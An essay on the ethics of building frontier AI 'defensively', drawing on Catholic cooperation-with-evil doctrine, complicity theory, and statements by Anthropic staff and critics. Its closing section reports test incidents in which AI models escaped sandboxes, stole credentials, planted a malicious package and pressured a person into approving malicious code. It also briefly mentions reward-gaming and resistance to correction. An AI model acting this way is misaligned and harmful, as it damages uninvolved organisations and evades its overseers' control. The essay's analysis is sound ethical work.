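# Cooperation with Evil and the Argument for Building Frontier AI Defensively

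## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of the day and the work of making stronger ones. A handful of companies do most of that work. Some of them say the technology could do catastrophic harm, perhaps killing very many people, but they continue to build it. They argue that powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so careful developers should lead because otherwise careless ones will. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has stated this position most fully. In its document on how it wants Claude to behave, published in January and quoted by Business Today (2026), the company said that AI might be one of the most "potentially dangerous technologies in human history" and acknowledged that it was developing the technology anyway.

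Defensive building here means building a dangerous technology so that less careful developers do not lead in it. A safety-focused lab is a company that builds frontier AI and says it does so to reduce AI's dangers. People made this kind of argument long before AI. Doctors who stay on at bad hospitals and physicists who join weapons programmes often say that somebody worse would otherwise take the post. Catholic moral theologians have an old doctrine for such cases, called cooperation with evil, about when a person may do something that helps someone else do wrong. Secular philosophers and lawyers address many of the same questions under the name of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits.

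### What the danger is

Developers train today's frontier systems on large amounts of text and other data. The systems write, program, answer technical questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with nobody directing each step. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code that the major AI companies use. The generality of these systems makes the moral question hard. A firm that makes poison gas knows roughly what its customers want it for, whereas an AI developer sells a model whose ability to help a student with organic chemistry would also help a poisoner.

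Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network or make a disease more contagious may lack the skill, and a capable enough AI system could supply it. In such cases, a human commits the wrong with a tool that somebody else made.

Systems may also pursue goals that nobody wanted. Engineers train a model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than by writing its goals in directly, so it may learn something they did not intend. For example, a system rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat on them. In a far more capable system, the same fault could appear as deception or resistance to correction. Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI risks starts from this danger, which he calls autonomy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

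Racing between developers is another danger, and it makes the others worse. Each developer fears that a rival will get the customers or the military advantage, so even those that would rather go slowly are tempted to shorten their testing. Quartz reported that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap". The race is awkward for a developer that builds defensively, because it gives the race as its reason for building but adds a competitor by entering.

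In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to receive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as a warning of damage to civilisation unless people intervene quickly and well. But Amodei sells the product, and Quartz remarked that the essay doubles as a positioning statement, so his word cannot settle how large the risk is. The moral question can be examined without settling this. The case for defensive building depends on the danger being real, because if AI is no more hazardous than other software, there is nothing to defend against and the lab is a business like any other. One can therefore grant the company its premise and ask what follows from it.

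### Helping with someone else's wrong

Suppose a driver takes a passenger to a house, knowing that the passenger means to do something wrong there. The driver has helped, even though he has only driven. Catholic moralists call this cooperation, and they call the passenger, who commits the wrong, the principal agent. *Cooperation with Evil Reconsidered* (Rubio, 2017) finds such cases throughout the textbooks from which twentieth-century priests learned moral theology. Heribert Jone thought that an employee might sometimes have to drive customers to a brothel. Thomas Slater let a shop clerk sell goods that a buyer could misuse if refusing would seriously harm the clerk, and he allowed it more readily if the buyer could easily get the same goods elsewhere. That last point is an early, weaker form of the replaceability argument, the claim that one's act does no harm because someone else, perhaps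 worse, would have done it anyway.

Two people can give the same help and stand in different moral positions. In *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*, Flannery imagines two receptionists at a hospital that performs abortions among many other procedures. (The Church teaches that abortion is gravely wrong. A reader who disagrees can substitute an operation they do think wrong, such as taking a kidney from a prisoner who has refused.) One receptionist has never thought seriously about abortion and keeps visitors out of the operating room as he would during any procedure. His colleague knows that an abortion is taking place, supports abortion as a cause, and turns visitors away in support of it. Flannery counts the colleague's help as formal cooperation, which joins in the wrongdoer's bad will and which the Catholic tradition never permits. The first receptionist gives material cooperation,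 which helps with the act without sharing the bad will. Catholic theologians sometimes permit this, though Flannery does not excuse him automatically. He may have reason enough to stay if his family lives on his wage and he can find no other job, but he should leave if he could just as well work elsewhere.

Material help also varies in how close it is to the wrongful act. Immediate cooperation is taking part in the act itself, and mediate cooperation is supplying something that the act uses. Help is proximate when it is close to the act and remote when it is distant. Smith (1996), in *Ethical Quandary Forming Hospital Partnerships*, says that a liquor store clerk cooperates proximately with a customer's alcoholism and a bartender cooperates immediately. One could object that the bartender does not do the drinking, and such objections are common in the literature. A much more remote example,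 which Janet Sassi reported from a lecture by the Jesuit philosopher Joseph Koterski, is a postal worker who delivers cheques to an abortion clinic on his route.

A person needs a stronger reason to help with a wrong the closer the help is to it. Theologians call this a proportionate reason, meaning a good serious enough to justify tolerating the harm or wrong one helps along. Curran's *Cooperation* (1974) sets out the scale used in the textbooks. Wages are a sufficient reason for a hospital orderly, because his work is remote from the operations he disapproves of. A doctor who assists the surgeon needs a graver reason, such as the likely loss of his job. A pharmacist may hand poison to a man who plans to kill his wife if the man is pointing a gun at him. But no private advantage can excuse help that is both close and necessary to a grave public evil. This rule bears on any company whose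 product might endanger the public.

In this literature, scandal means conduct that leads others into wrongdoing, whether or not it shocks anybody. A respected surgeon who joins a disreputable clinic may do nothing wrong in the operating room but still lead younger doctors to believe the clinic is sound.

### Where the doctrine came from

Most of this vocabulary is newer than one might expect. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian Catholic writers usually consult first, did not distinguish formal from material cooperation, as Curran points out. He discussed people who help wrongdoers when he asked who must compensate the victim of an injustice. He also held that a craftsman sins by making things, such as idols, that nobody can use without sin.

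The casuists, moralists who reasoned from particular cases, did the detailed work on cooperation with evil. Many of them were seventeenth-century Jesuits. They disagreed about how much to excuse, and popes intervened against the extremes on both sides. In 1679 Rome condemned sixty-five propositions, including the claim that a servant who helped his master climb to a woman's window to rape her did not sin mortally if he acted out of fear. Theologians then had to explain why that claim was wrong and when helping a wrongdoer could be excused.

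Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787) wrote his moral theology by expanding a manual by the Jesuit Hermann Busenbaum over successive editions. Flannery traces the words "formal" and "material" to Liguori's predecessors. Liguori's own contribution was to define cooperation as formal when the helper adds to the other person's bad will, and material when the helper adds only to the bad action. Curran credits him with the framework that Catholic writers have used ever since.

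Priests learned that framework from the seminary manuals, textbooks that prepared them to judge what people told them in confession. The manuals' cases are mostly about servants, clerks, nurses and factory workers, who have little power and cannot afford to lose their jobs. Rubio finds the writers more lenient with these people than their reputation suggests, though she grants the usual complaint that they worried too much about immodest dresses and too little about violence, racism or economic injustice. They were also modest about their results. Henry Davis, an English Jesuit and one of the best of them, thought cooperation as difficult a question as any in moral theology. Griffin (2014) noted with some surprise that the US Supreme Court cited Davis in a footnote that year, when it excused two families' businesses from a rule about insuring their employees' contraception.

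By the 1990s the cooperator was often an institution. Catholic hospitals in the United States were forming partnerships with hospitals that sterilised patients or performed abortions, and their managers wanted to know how far they could cooperate. Keenan (1997), in *Institutional Cooperation and the Ethical and Religious Directives*, records that the American bishops needed six years and eleven drafts to put the principle into their rules for hospitals. Theologians supplied worked cases to make it clearer, but the bishops solved them differently from one another, and the drafting committee took them out. An eight-year dialogue among Catholic scholars, reported in Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association, clarified the differences between two positions but did not remove them. This record suggests that the doctrine may not give a quick verdict on an AI lab. It can still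 produce agreement where the help is remote and the need plain. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the Vatican's doctrinal office allowed Catholics to use vaccines with a link to abortion where they had no alternative (*The 'Ethical' COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives*).

Keenan also discusses cases in which someone cooperates in order to limit the harm. In one, a man is about to beat his children with a baseball bat, and his wife offers him a belt instead. Defensive building is closer to this case than to those of the clerk or the receptionist, since the lab enters a dangerous activity in the hope of making it less deadly. But the wife can see the bat and knows that a belt will do less damage, whereas a lab has to guess what its rivals will do and whether its own product will be less harmful than theirs.

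### Double effect and complicity

The neighbouring doctrine of double effect concerns acts with one good and one bad effect. It permits such an act if the agent does not intend the bad effect and meets other conditions, among them that the good is weighty enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Aquinas's view that a man may strike an attacker to save his own life, even if the blow kills, provided he does not aim at the death and uses no more force than he needs. The usual modern illustration compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target and foresees that civilians nearby will die. The other deliberately kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. Defenders of double effect allow the first attack and condemn the second. Oderberg (2017), in *Co-operation in the age of Hobby Lobby*, argues that material cooperation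 has the same structure, with another person's wrongdoing as the unintended bad effect.

Secular writers on complicity tend to ask how much a person contributed and whether the contribution was worth making. Lepora and Goodin, whose book *On Complicity and Compromise* draws on emergency medical work in conflict zones, hold that contributing to a wrong remains wrong in itself but may still be the right thing to do if nothing else will achieve some greater good. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contribution. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that accomplices always make a causal difference through what the principal does. Others think that people are responsible for what they take part in even when their part changes nothing. A lab that made no difference to the harm could therefore be an accomplice on this second view, but not on Gardner's.

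### What a secular reader can use

The Catholic material is useful to a reader with no religion because it offers a detailed method for judging shared wrongdoing, tested by three centuries of argument over actual cases. It separates questions that people confuse in heated disputes, such as whether the helper wanted the result, how close the help came to the wrong, whether the wrongdoer could have managed without it, and what the helper stood to lose by refusing. Oderberg thinks the theologians only codified common sense, and he illustrates this with cases in which nobody does wrong. A man who plugs in his neighbour's new mower and explains the controls cooperates formally with the mowing. A woman who lends a friend money, knowing the friend will spend it on beer and wishing otherwise, cooperates materially with the purchase. Hamel's *Cooperation* (2012), written for Catholic hospitals, also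 treats the problem as one for people of any faith or none.

Such a reader can set aside the Church's authority, its list of wrongful acts, which includes contraception and sterilisation, and the language of sin. The absolute ban on formal cooperation is harder to drop, because much of the framework depends on it. Someone who judges acts by their results alone will reject the ban. Others may keep it as a very strong presumption, as some philosophers do with double effect's ban on using harm as a means.

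The method also tends to be abused in a particular way. Hamel reports a complaint by the Australian bishop Anthony Fisher that some moralists act like tax lawyers, finding a permitted category for whatever the client wants to do. Keenan's remedy is to treat the principle as a guide to how little one can cooperate, never as a licence to cooperate.

### The order of the questions

Anyone judging defensive building, whether a founder, an employee or an outsider, first needs the strongest version of the argument its defenders can give. They then need to establish whose wrong is in question. If a lab's own system does the harm, the lab may be the principal agent, in which case the rules on cooperation do not apply. If the lab is helping someone else do wrong, its intention and its closeness to the act determine whether the cooperation is formal and, if not, how strong a reason it needs. If the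 harm is a side effect of the lab's own work, the proper test is double effect.

Both routes lead to a claim about what would happen if the lab did not build, so the first question is whether someone worse would take its place. The next is how much weight the lab's own contribution carries. The closest experience on this comes from doctors who have worked for bad regimes and bad institutions. The report then considers how the lab's example affects governments, rivals and recruits. If building is still permissible after these questions, it remains so only while the facts that justify it hold. The last questions are therefore what should make a lab stop, and whether it should ever accept a unilateral pause, in which one developer stops work while its rivals continue.

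## Stating the argument for building defensively

People who build frontier AI for the sake of safety rarely set out their reasoning step by step. The strongest form of their argument has four premises.

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not this lab builds it.
2. A careful lab at the frontier makes the outcome safer, through research on strong models, norms that other developers copy, and influence on the law.
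3. The risk that the lab adds is smaller than the risk it removes.
4. No permissible alternative does as well.

The conclusion is that the lab is morally permitted to build frontier AI. Someone can accept this argument and still wish that nobody were building such systems, and some of Anthropic's own staff do wish that.

The argument depends on all of its premises. If powerful AI were not coming anyway, the lab would be creating the danger it says it guards against. If a careful lab made nothing safer, it would just be another competitor. A lab that removed some risk but added more would leave everyone worse off, and one that reduced risk slightly overall might have done more good in a way that endangered nobody.

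The argument also has an unstated assumption that building a dangerous AI system is the kind of act that good results can justify. It needs this assumption because its premises compare outcomes, while its conclusion is about what the lab may do. An official who takes a bribe so that a greedier colleague cannot take a larger one may leave the public better off, but most people would still say he did wrong.

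### Where the argument came from

The reasoning is older than Anthropic. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, somebody other than Google should develop it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

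Anthropic was then founded as a more careful alternative to OpenAI, as OpenAI had been to Google. Seven former OpenAI employees started the company in 2021, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Former staff told Nolan that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with so powerful a technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei. Within six years, OpenAI had gone from being the careful alternative to being, in the eyes of its own former employees, careless enough to justify founding another lab. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason to ask how long a lab stays careful.

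The fullest early statement is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company expected AI to have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, because developers kept training models with more computing power, which predictably improved them. Anthropic said it might have preferred the change to take centuries but had to prepare for what it expected rather than what it hoped for. It also acknowledged that working on AI might have biased its forecast.

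*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's January 2026 document on Claude's behaviour, gives a much shorter version of the argument. It calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. This covers the first two premises, but the passage does not compare the added risk with the risk removed or discuss what else the company might have done.

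The same document adds that sales of Claude pay for research on frontier models and give Anthropic more say over policy and industry norms, so commercial success is "central to our mission". A critic therefore cannot refute the argument just by pointing to the company's size. But Anthropic can also use this reasoning to describe almost any profitable decision as a contribution to safety.

### Whether powerful AI is coming anyway

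Holden Karnofsky defended this premise at length in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic that year. He has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, Daniela Amodei, who is its president.

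Many people who fear AI think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. If AI companies race only because the others race, then joining in resembles littering, where each person's contribution is small and everyone would prefer that nobody did it. Karnofsky accepts the moral rule behind the comparison, that people should act as they would want others who think like them to act. But he denies that the comparison fits AI. He thinks too many developers either do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, and would be delighted to see Anthropic withdraw, since that would improve their chances of winning and help them recruit.

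He then considers a stronger case, in which everyone who shares his fears refuses to have anything to do with AI companies. He expects that progress would slow slightly, mostly because fewer people would be working on it, and that the remaining companies would get the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay in itself but thinks the overall result would be worse.

On that answer, if progress would slow a little without safety-minded developers, then they are speeding it up a little now. A single lab may be unable to change whether powerful AI arrives but still affect when it does, and an earlier arrival leaves less time to learn how to control it. The premise is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about whether powerful AI will arrive than as a claim about when.

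Jacob Coxon rejected this way of thinking in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had worked on training models there and, before that, at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he thinks researchers at both companies see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which helps people justify pushing ahead. Coxon is an unusually credible critic in one respect, because he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He also told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with rivals, but he feared it would have to.

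If Coxon is right, the premise is partly self-fulfilling, because each lab's belief that the others will not stop gives it a reason not to stop either. Anthropic's position gives him some support. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a review of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will not otherwise slow the frontier unless the whole industry does. A company that would slow down if the others did faces a coordination problem with any rival that would do the same. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on how many rivals would keep going even if the others slowed down, which is a factual question about particular companies and governments.

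### What a careful lab can do

Anthropic's 2023 case for working at the frontier starts with the needs of safety research. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case nobody can study them on weaker ones. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and correct its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how methods that work on today's models perform on larger ones. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that convincing evidence of this will come only from work on them.

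Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that researchers who are too cautious would end up studying systems far behind the frontier. Its example of handling this trade-off was the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022, kept for research, and began to release only when the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed.

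Karnofsky's case is more about influence. A frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. He calls the cost of safety a tax, and thinks a company that makes good decisions can get a large benefit for a very small tax. It can also attract talented people who want to work somewhere responsible, which pressures other employers to improve. Its knowledge of what the strongest models can do is useful to the public, and the safety policies it tries out on itself can become models for regulators. Karnofsky thinks companies can't bring the risk down to a low level by themselves, and that doing so will take government policy that binds everyone to the same rules.

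He adds a more hopeful argument about timing. If developers build systems of roughly human ability and keep them under control for even a few months, those systems could do the equivalent of millions of years of human safety work before anything much stronger arrives. Who was in charge of them during those months would matter a great deal, which is perhaps the best reason for a careful lab to be in the lead instead of close behind.

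Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, was unconvinced by Anthropic's 2023 statement. In *Anthropic*, a page of his public notes, he complains that the company did not discuss incentives. He argues that its founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to go faster, and that anyone who claims they will resist needs to explain how. He also asks why other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work. Karnofsky's points about cheap measures and recruitment are a reasonable answer to the second complaint, but they explain how such influence could work and are not evidence that it has.

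Anthropic's main answer to the complaint about incentives is its legal structure. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, in this case developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, but the seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders. Mowshowitz, who read the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The safeguard therefore still depends heavily on the founders, who are among the people whose incentives worried Matuschak.

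Far more money is at stake now than when he wrote. Nolan reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees when it went public in November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion, though its value later fell towards $1 trillion. A company spokesperson told her that Anthropic still aims to get AI companies to compete on safety.

### Comparing the risk added with the risk removed

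A little arithmetic shows what this premise claims. Let *r* be the amount by which the lab reduces the risk of catastrophe from other developers. Let *a* be the chance that its own systems cause one, and *s* the extra risk from rivals who hurry because the lab exists. The premise holds when

*r* > *a* + *s*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe without the lab is 20 per cent. The lab's research, example and lobbying lower that by 6 points, its own systems raise it by 3, and its effect on the race raises it by 1, which leaves 18 per cent. Someone who judges only by results should be glad the lab exists. But the lab itself now has a 3 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and the people who would die never agreed to the exchange. The premise can therefore be true of an extremely dangerous company.

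How large *r* can be depends on how hard the safety problem is. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. If safety is fairly easy, a careful lab makes little difference to catastrophic risk, because disaster was unlikely anyway. If it is hard but soluble, the research could be decisive. If nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people, even the most careful lab cannot make one safe, and its useful work is to prove the danger and warn others. Anthropic wrote that it should act as though this last case might be true until it had enough evidence that it was not. On that view, the premise needs rechecking as evidence comes in.

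The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of whether AI systems really have the aims their developers intend), publicly agreed with him about the danger. Stanciuc quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 per cent. Hubinger also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe, and was "not clearly on track" to have one. This makes a large *r* harder to believe in, since much of the benefit was supposed to come from making superintelligence safe. It does not refute the premise, which compares a world with Anthropic to a world without it, because both could be terrible.

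Other critics think *a* is the larger number. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows regard Anthropic as the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Nolan does not give their reasons, but Mowshowitz suggests a possible one. As he reads the share filing, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. More than a hundred people, including Coxon, demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement.

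### Whether anything else would do as well

A founder with money and talented colleagues could fund independent research, help a government test models, or campaign for a halt. Anthropic argued in 2023 that research confined to smaller models would miss the important problems. That is a reason against independent research, but not against campaigning for a halt, which aims to stop anyone from building the large models.

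The case is weaker still for individuals. Karnofsky thinks an AI company will be the best place for many people to reduce the danger, but also that outside groups have their own advantages and can achieve just as much. Somebody who takes his view can say only that the lab suited them better, since equally good work was available elsewhere.

The word "permissible" rules out options such as sabotaging a competitor, however effective. It also applies to the lab's own plan, so a defender cannot reject other people's methods as wrong in themselves and then justify building by its results alone.

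### Joe Carlsmith's case for joining

Carlsmith, a philosopher, accepts nearly all of the critics' points but joined Anthropic anyway. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led a team that studied how advanced AI might transform or destroy the world. In a November 2025 essay, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, he explained why he was leaving to help design Claude's character. Two months later he was a lead author of the constitution.

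He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's entire future in double digits. He says there is a serious chance that Anthropic, his new employer, will cause the extinction or disempowerment of humanity or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He does not think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence justify anyone building it with today's understanding of safety. The only viable justification he sees is that somebody else will build it anyway, and he adds that people can give bad versions of this excuse, for example when they just want to be part of the action.

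He also does not think anyone has an adequate plan. He had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising one he could find, which he summarises as getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. The lucky case is that controlling superintelligence needs no great scientific advance. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems weaker than superintelligence to make that advance very quickly. Those systems might have hidden faults or be working against their makers. Researchers also could not learn from their worst mistakes, because the first one could leave no chance to try again.

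Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he believes it does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A frontier company can publish evidence of alarming behaviour in its own models, share its safety research, set an example to the industry and argue for sensible regulation. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that they outweigh its contribution to the race. He prefers the AI industry with Anthropic to the one he imagines without it, but warns that this comparison can mislead, because one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also distrusts any story in which the company does the right thing even though it would cripple its business.

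He considers the objection that people caught in a race should follow the rule they would want every racer to follow. He replies, much as Karnofsky does, that some developers intend to press ahead whatever anyone else does, so a careful lab's restraint would not be part of a general one. He concludes that a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid Anthropic's work, but that Anthropic need not shut down alone in the world as it is. He would support the right kind of worldwide limit on building superintelligence, and he thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own.

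Carlsmith also says it might be right for him to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. By default a new employee strengthens whatever the organisation is doing, but a particular person's work can counteract it. He recognises that good results would not settle whether taking the job is permissible, but it seems right to him for certain people he knows, including Hubinger, to do safety work inside AI companies. An intuition about admired colleagues is weak support for so serious a conclusion, and the older literature on cooperation can provide a firmer basis.

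One reader of the essay asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real, and that anyone who holds shares stands to lose a great deal if the company chooses safety over sales. He decided to accept them for now, partly to give money away and partly for ordinary reasons such as security and family, but said he might change his mind. Another Anthropic employee replied that shares affect his own judgement far less than his social circle and his attachment to a good job do. If that is right, giving up the shares would solve only the smaller part of the problem.

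### The debate over taking jobs at labs

Most people who face this question are deciding about a job rather than a company. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued over whether it is ethical to work at companies that make AI more capable. They drew their sides at random, so neither was necessarily giving his own opinion, and they spent under two hours looking for the best arguments.

Ben defended taking such jobs on four grounds. First, a person may have a concrete way to prevent the disaster, as he thought some engineers had when they worked on the safety of the first atomic bombs. He would accept even a one-in-ten chance of success if the mechanism were clear. Second, a person may be able to limit the damage from inside a corrupt institution and resign publicly when it does something unusually bad. Third, a senior person may use the position to tell the world how dangerous the work is. Fourth,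 and here Ben was reluctant, a person may keep power in the hope of using it well later. He said that if half the Nazis had been secret opponents who stayed to moderate the party, they would plainly have made the wrong choice. He suspected that nobody should rely on this fourth ground when the danger is human extinction.

Lawrence replied that these situations hardly ever arise. Pay and prestige already draw too many people into the labs, and the same pressures make it hard to think clearly once there. Much of what passes for safety work also makes the product better. People who promise to leave if the company crosses some line rarely name the line, and he doubted that many of those who name one keep to it. He allowed an exception for researchers who need access to unreleased models or a lot of computing power, have real academic freedom, and can resist money and peer pressure. He thought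 almost nobody meets all these conditions.

By the end they agreed that joining could be right in principle, and that perhaps fewer than ten of the thousands who had joined citing safety fitted one of Ben's descriptions. Ben suggested that a recruit could publish red lines in advance and appoint three outsiders, any two of whom could order them to resign. If a lab refused to hire somebody on those terms, he argued, that would be good evidence against working there. Lawrence thought few people would agree to such terms. He also thought there was plenty of useful work outside the labs, whereas Ben thought many safety researchers would otherwise go to ordinary technology or trading firms, because independent organisations had too little money and too few posts.

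One of Lawrence's points is now partly out of date. He said that nobody could build a company worth $10 billion while its leaders told the world that their technology would kill everyone. Hubinger has since said something close to that while holding a senior post at a company worth a hundred times as much, and Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But neither statement was an appeal to the public to stop the company, which was what Ben had in mind.

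One reader objected that both debaters had missed the main argument, which is that a less careful group would take the lead if safety-minded people stayed away from the most careful one. He compared these people to the scientists who joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany was not close to building one. The reader thought the scientists had chosen rightly given what they knew, and he may be correct, but the comparison also shows that careful people can honestly believe in a rival that does not exist. The scientists acted on that belief, and others decided how to use the bomb they built.

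### The test for each premise

The disputes call for different kinds of evidence, and the moral traditions described earlier have a test for each.

| Claim | What would defeat it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI is coming anyway | Rivals would slow down too, or the lab brings the danger forward | Replaceability: would someone worse really take the lab's place? |
| A careful lab makes the outcome safer | Rivals ignore its example, or its need for money wins | What its help achieves, as with doctors in bad institutions; whether its example gives scandal |
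| It removes more risk than it adds | Its own systems or its effect on the race outweigh the benefit | Double effect and proportionate reason |
| No permissible alternative does as well | Outside work, public refusal or stopping would do as much | The duty to resist, and the conditions for stopping |
| Building is the kind of act that good results can justify | The lab is itself the wrongdoer, or shares a wrongdoer's purpose | Principal agent; formal and material cooperation |

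The assumption in the last row has to be examined first, because if building such a system is wrong in the way that taking a bribe is wrong, favourable risk figures cannot justify it. Whether it is wrong in that way depends on whose wrong it is when an AI system does harm.

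## Deciding whether the lab does the wrong or helps with it

The doctrine of cooperation applies only to people who help with someone else's wrong. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, explains the difference with two armed bank robberies. In the first, the getaway driver belongs to the gang. He may never enter the bank, but he is one of the robbers, and Farrell calls him a coordinate agent. In the second, the driver is either a taxi driver waiting for customers he dropped off at the bank or a man driving under threat. He is a cooperator, and the doctrine may excuse him, but it cannot excuse the gang's driver, because the robbery is his own.

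Defenders of a safety-focused lab often say it is caught up in a race that others began, which makes it sound like the taxi driver. That may be a fair description of its dealings with rivals. But if the lab trains and deploys a system that then kills people without anyone having asked it to, it is hard to identify a wrongdoer whom the lab was helping.

One answer is that the lab was helping the system. Farrell's discussion of a careless smoker suggests why this answer fails. The smoker drops a lit cigarette into a bin of paper, a gust of wind knocks the bin over, and the house burns down. Albino Barrera, a Christian ethicist who borrows his idea of causes from the law of negligence, thinks the wind may mean that the smoker did not cause the fire. Farrell replies that the smoker is still responsible, because he was careless with the cigarette. A cat that knocks over a lamp also causes a fire,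 but nobody blames it, because it cannot act voluntarily.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system is more like the wind, the cat or an accomplice, but the lab's position hardly depends on the answer. If the system is a mere cause, the lab is in the smoker's position. If it is some kind of agent, the lab made it and gave it its task, so the lab is in the position of someone who gives orders. This holds even though a company's directors may never write any code. Farrell takes from Aquinas the example of an architect who need not set foot on the building site. The craftsmen's hammering produces a house only because they are following his design.

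The lab can do the wrong itself even if it doesn't want anyone to die. Aquinas held that a man who kills by accident is guilty of homicide if he was doing something unlawful, or something lawful without due care. His wrong is less deliberate than murder, but he still commits it himself.

### Harm the labs' systems have already done

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had told the models to attempt advanced attacks to test their abilities. ABC News (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that the models apparently chose Hugging Face without being told to,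 because it had information they needed for the task.

Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen there to get further into the company's systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed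 the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords, and stopped once it became clear that the companies were real. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. ABC News reports that one agent in the institute's tests invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious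 code.

Although these incidents are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, they are good evidence about who the principal agent would be. In each case a lab or a tester, not a criminal, started the system and told it to attack something, and it attacked strangers. The testers share the responsibility, but none of them is a separate wrongdoer whom the lab merely assisted. The security company Irregular, which ran the exercises in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, is something like a coordinate agent, and the British institute chose its own conditions.

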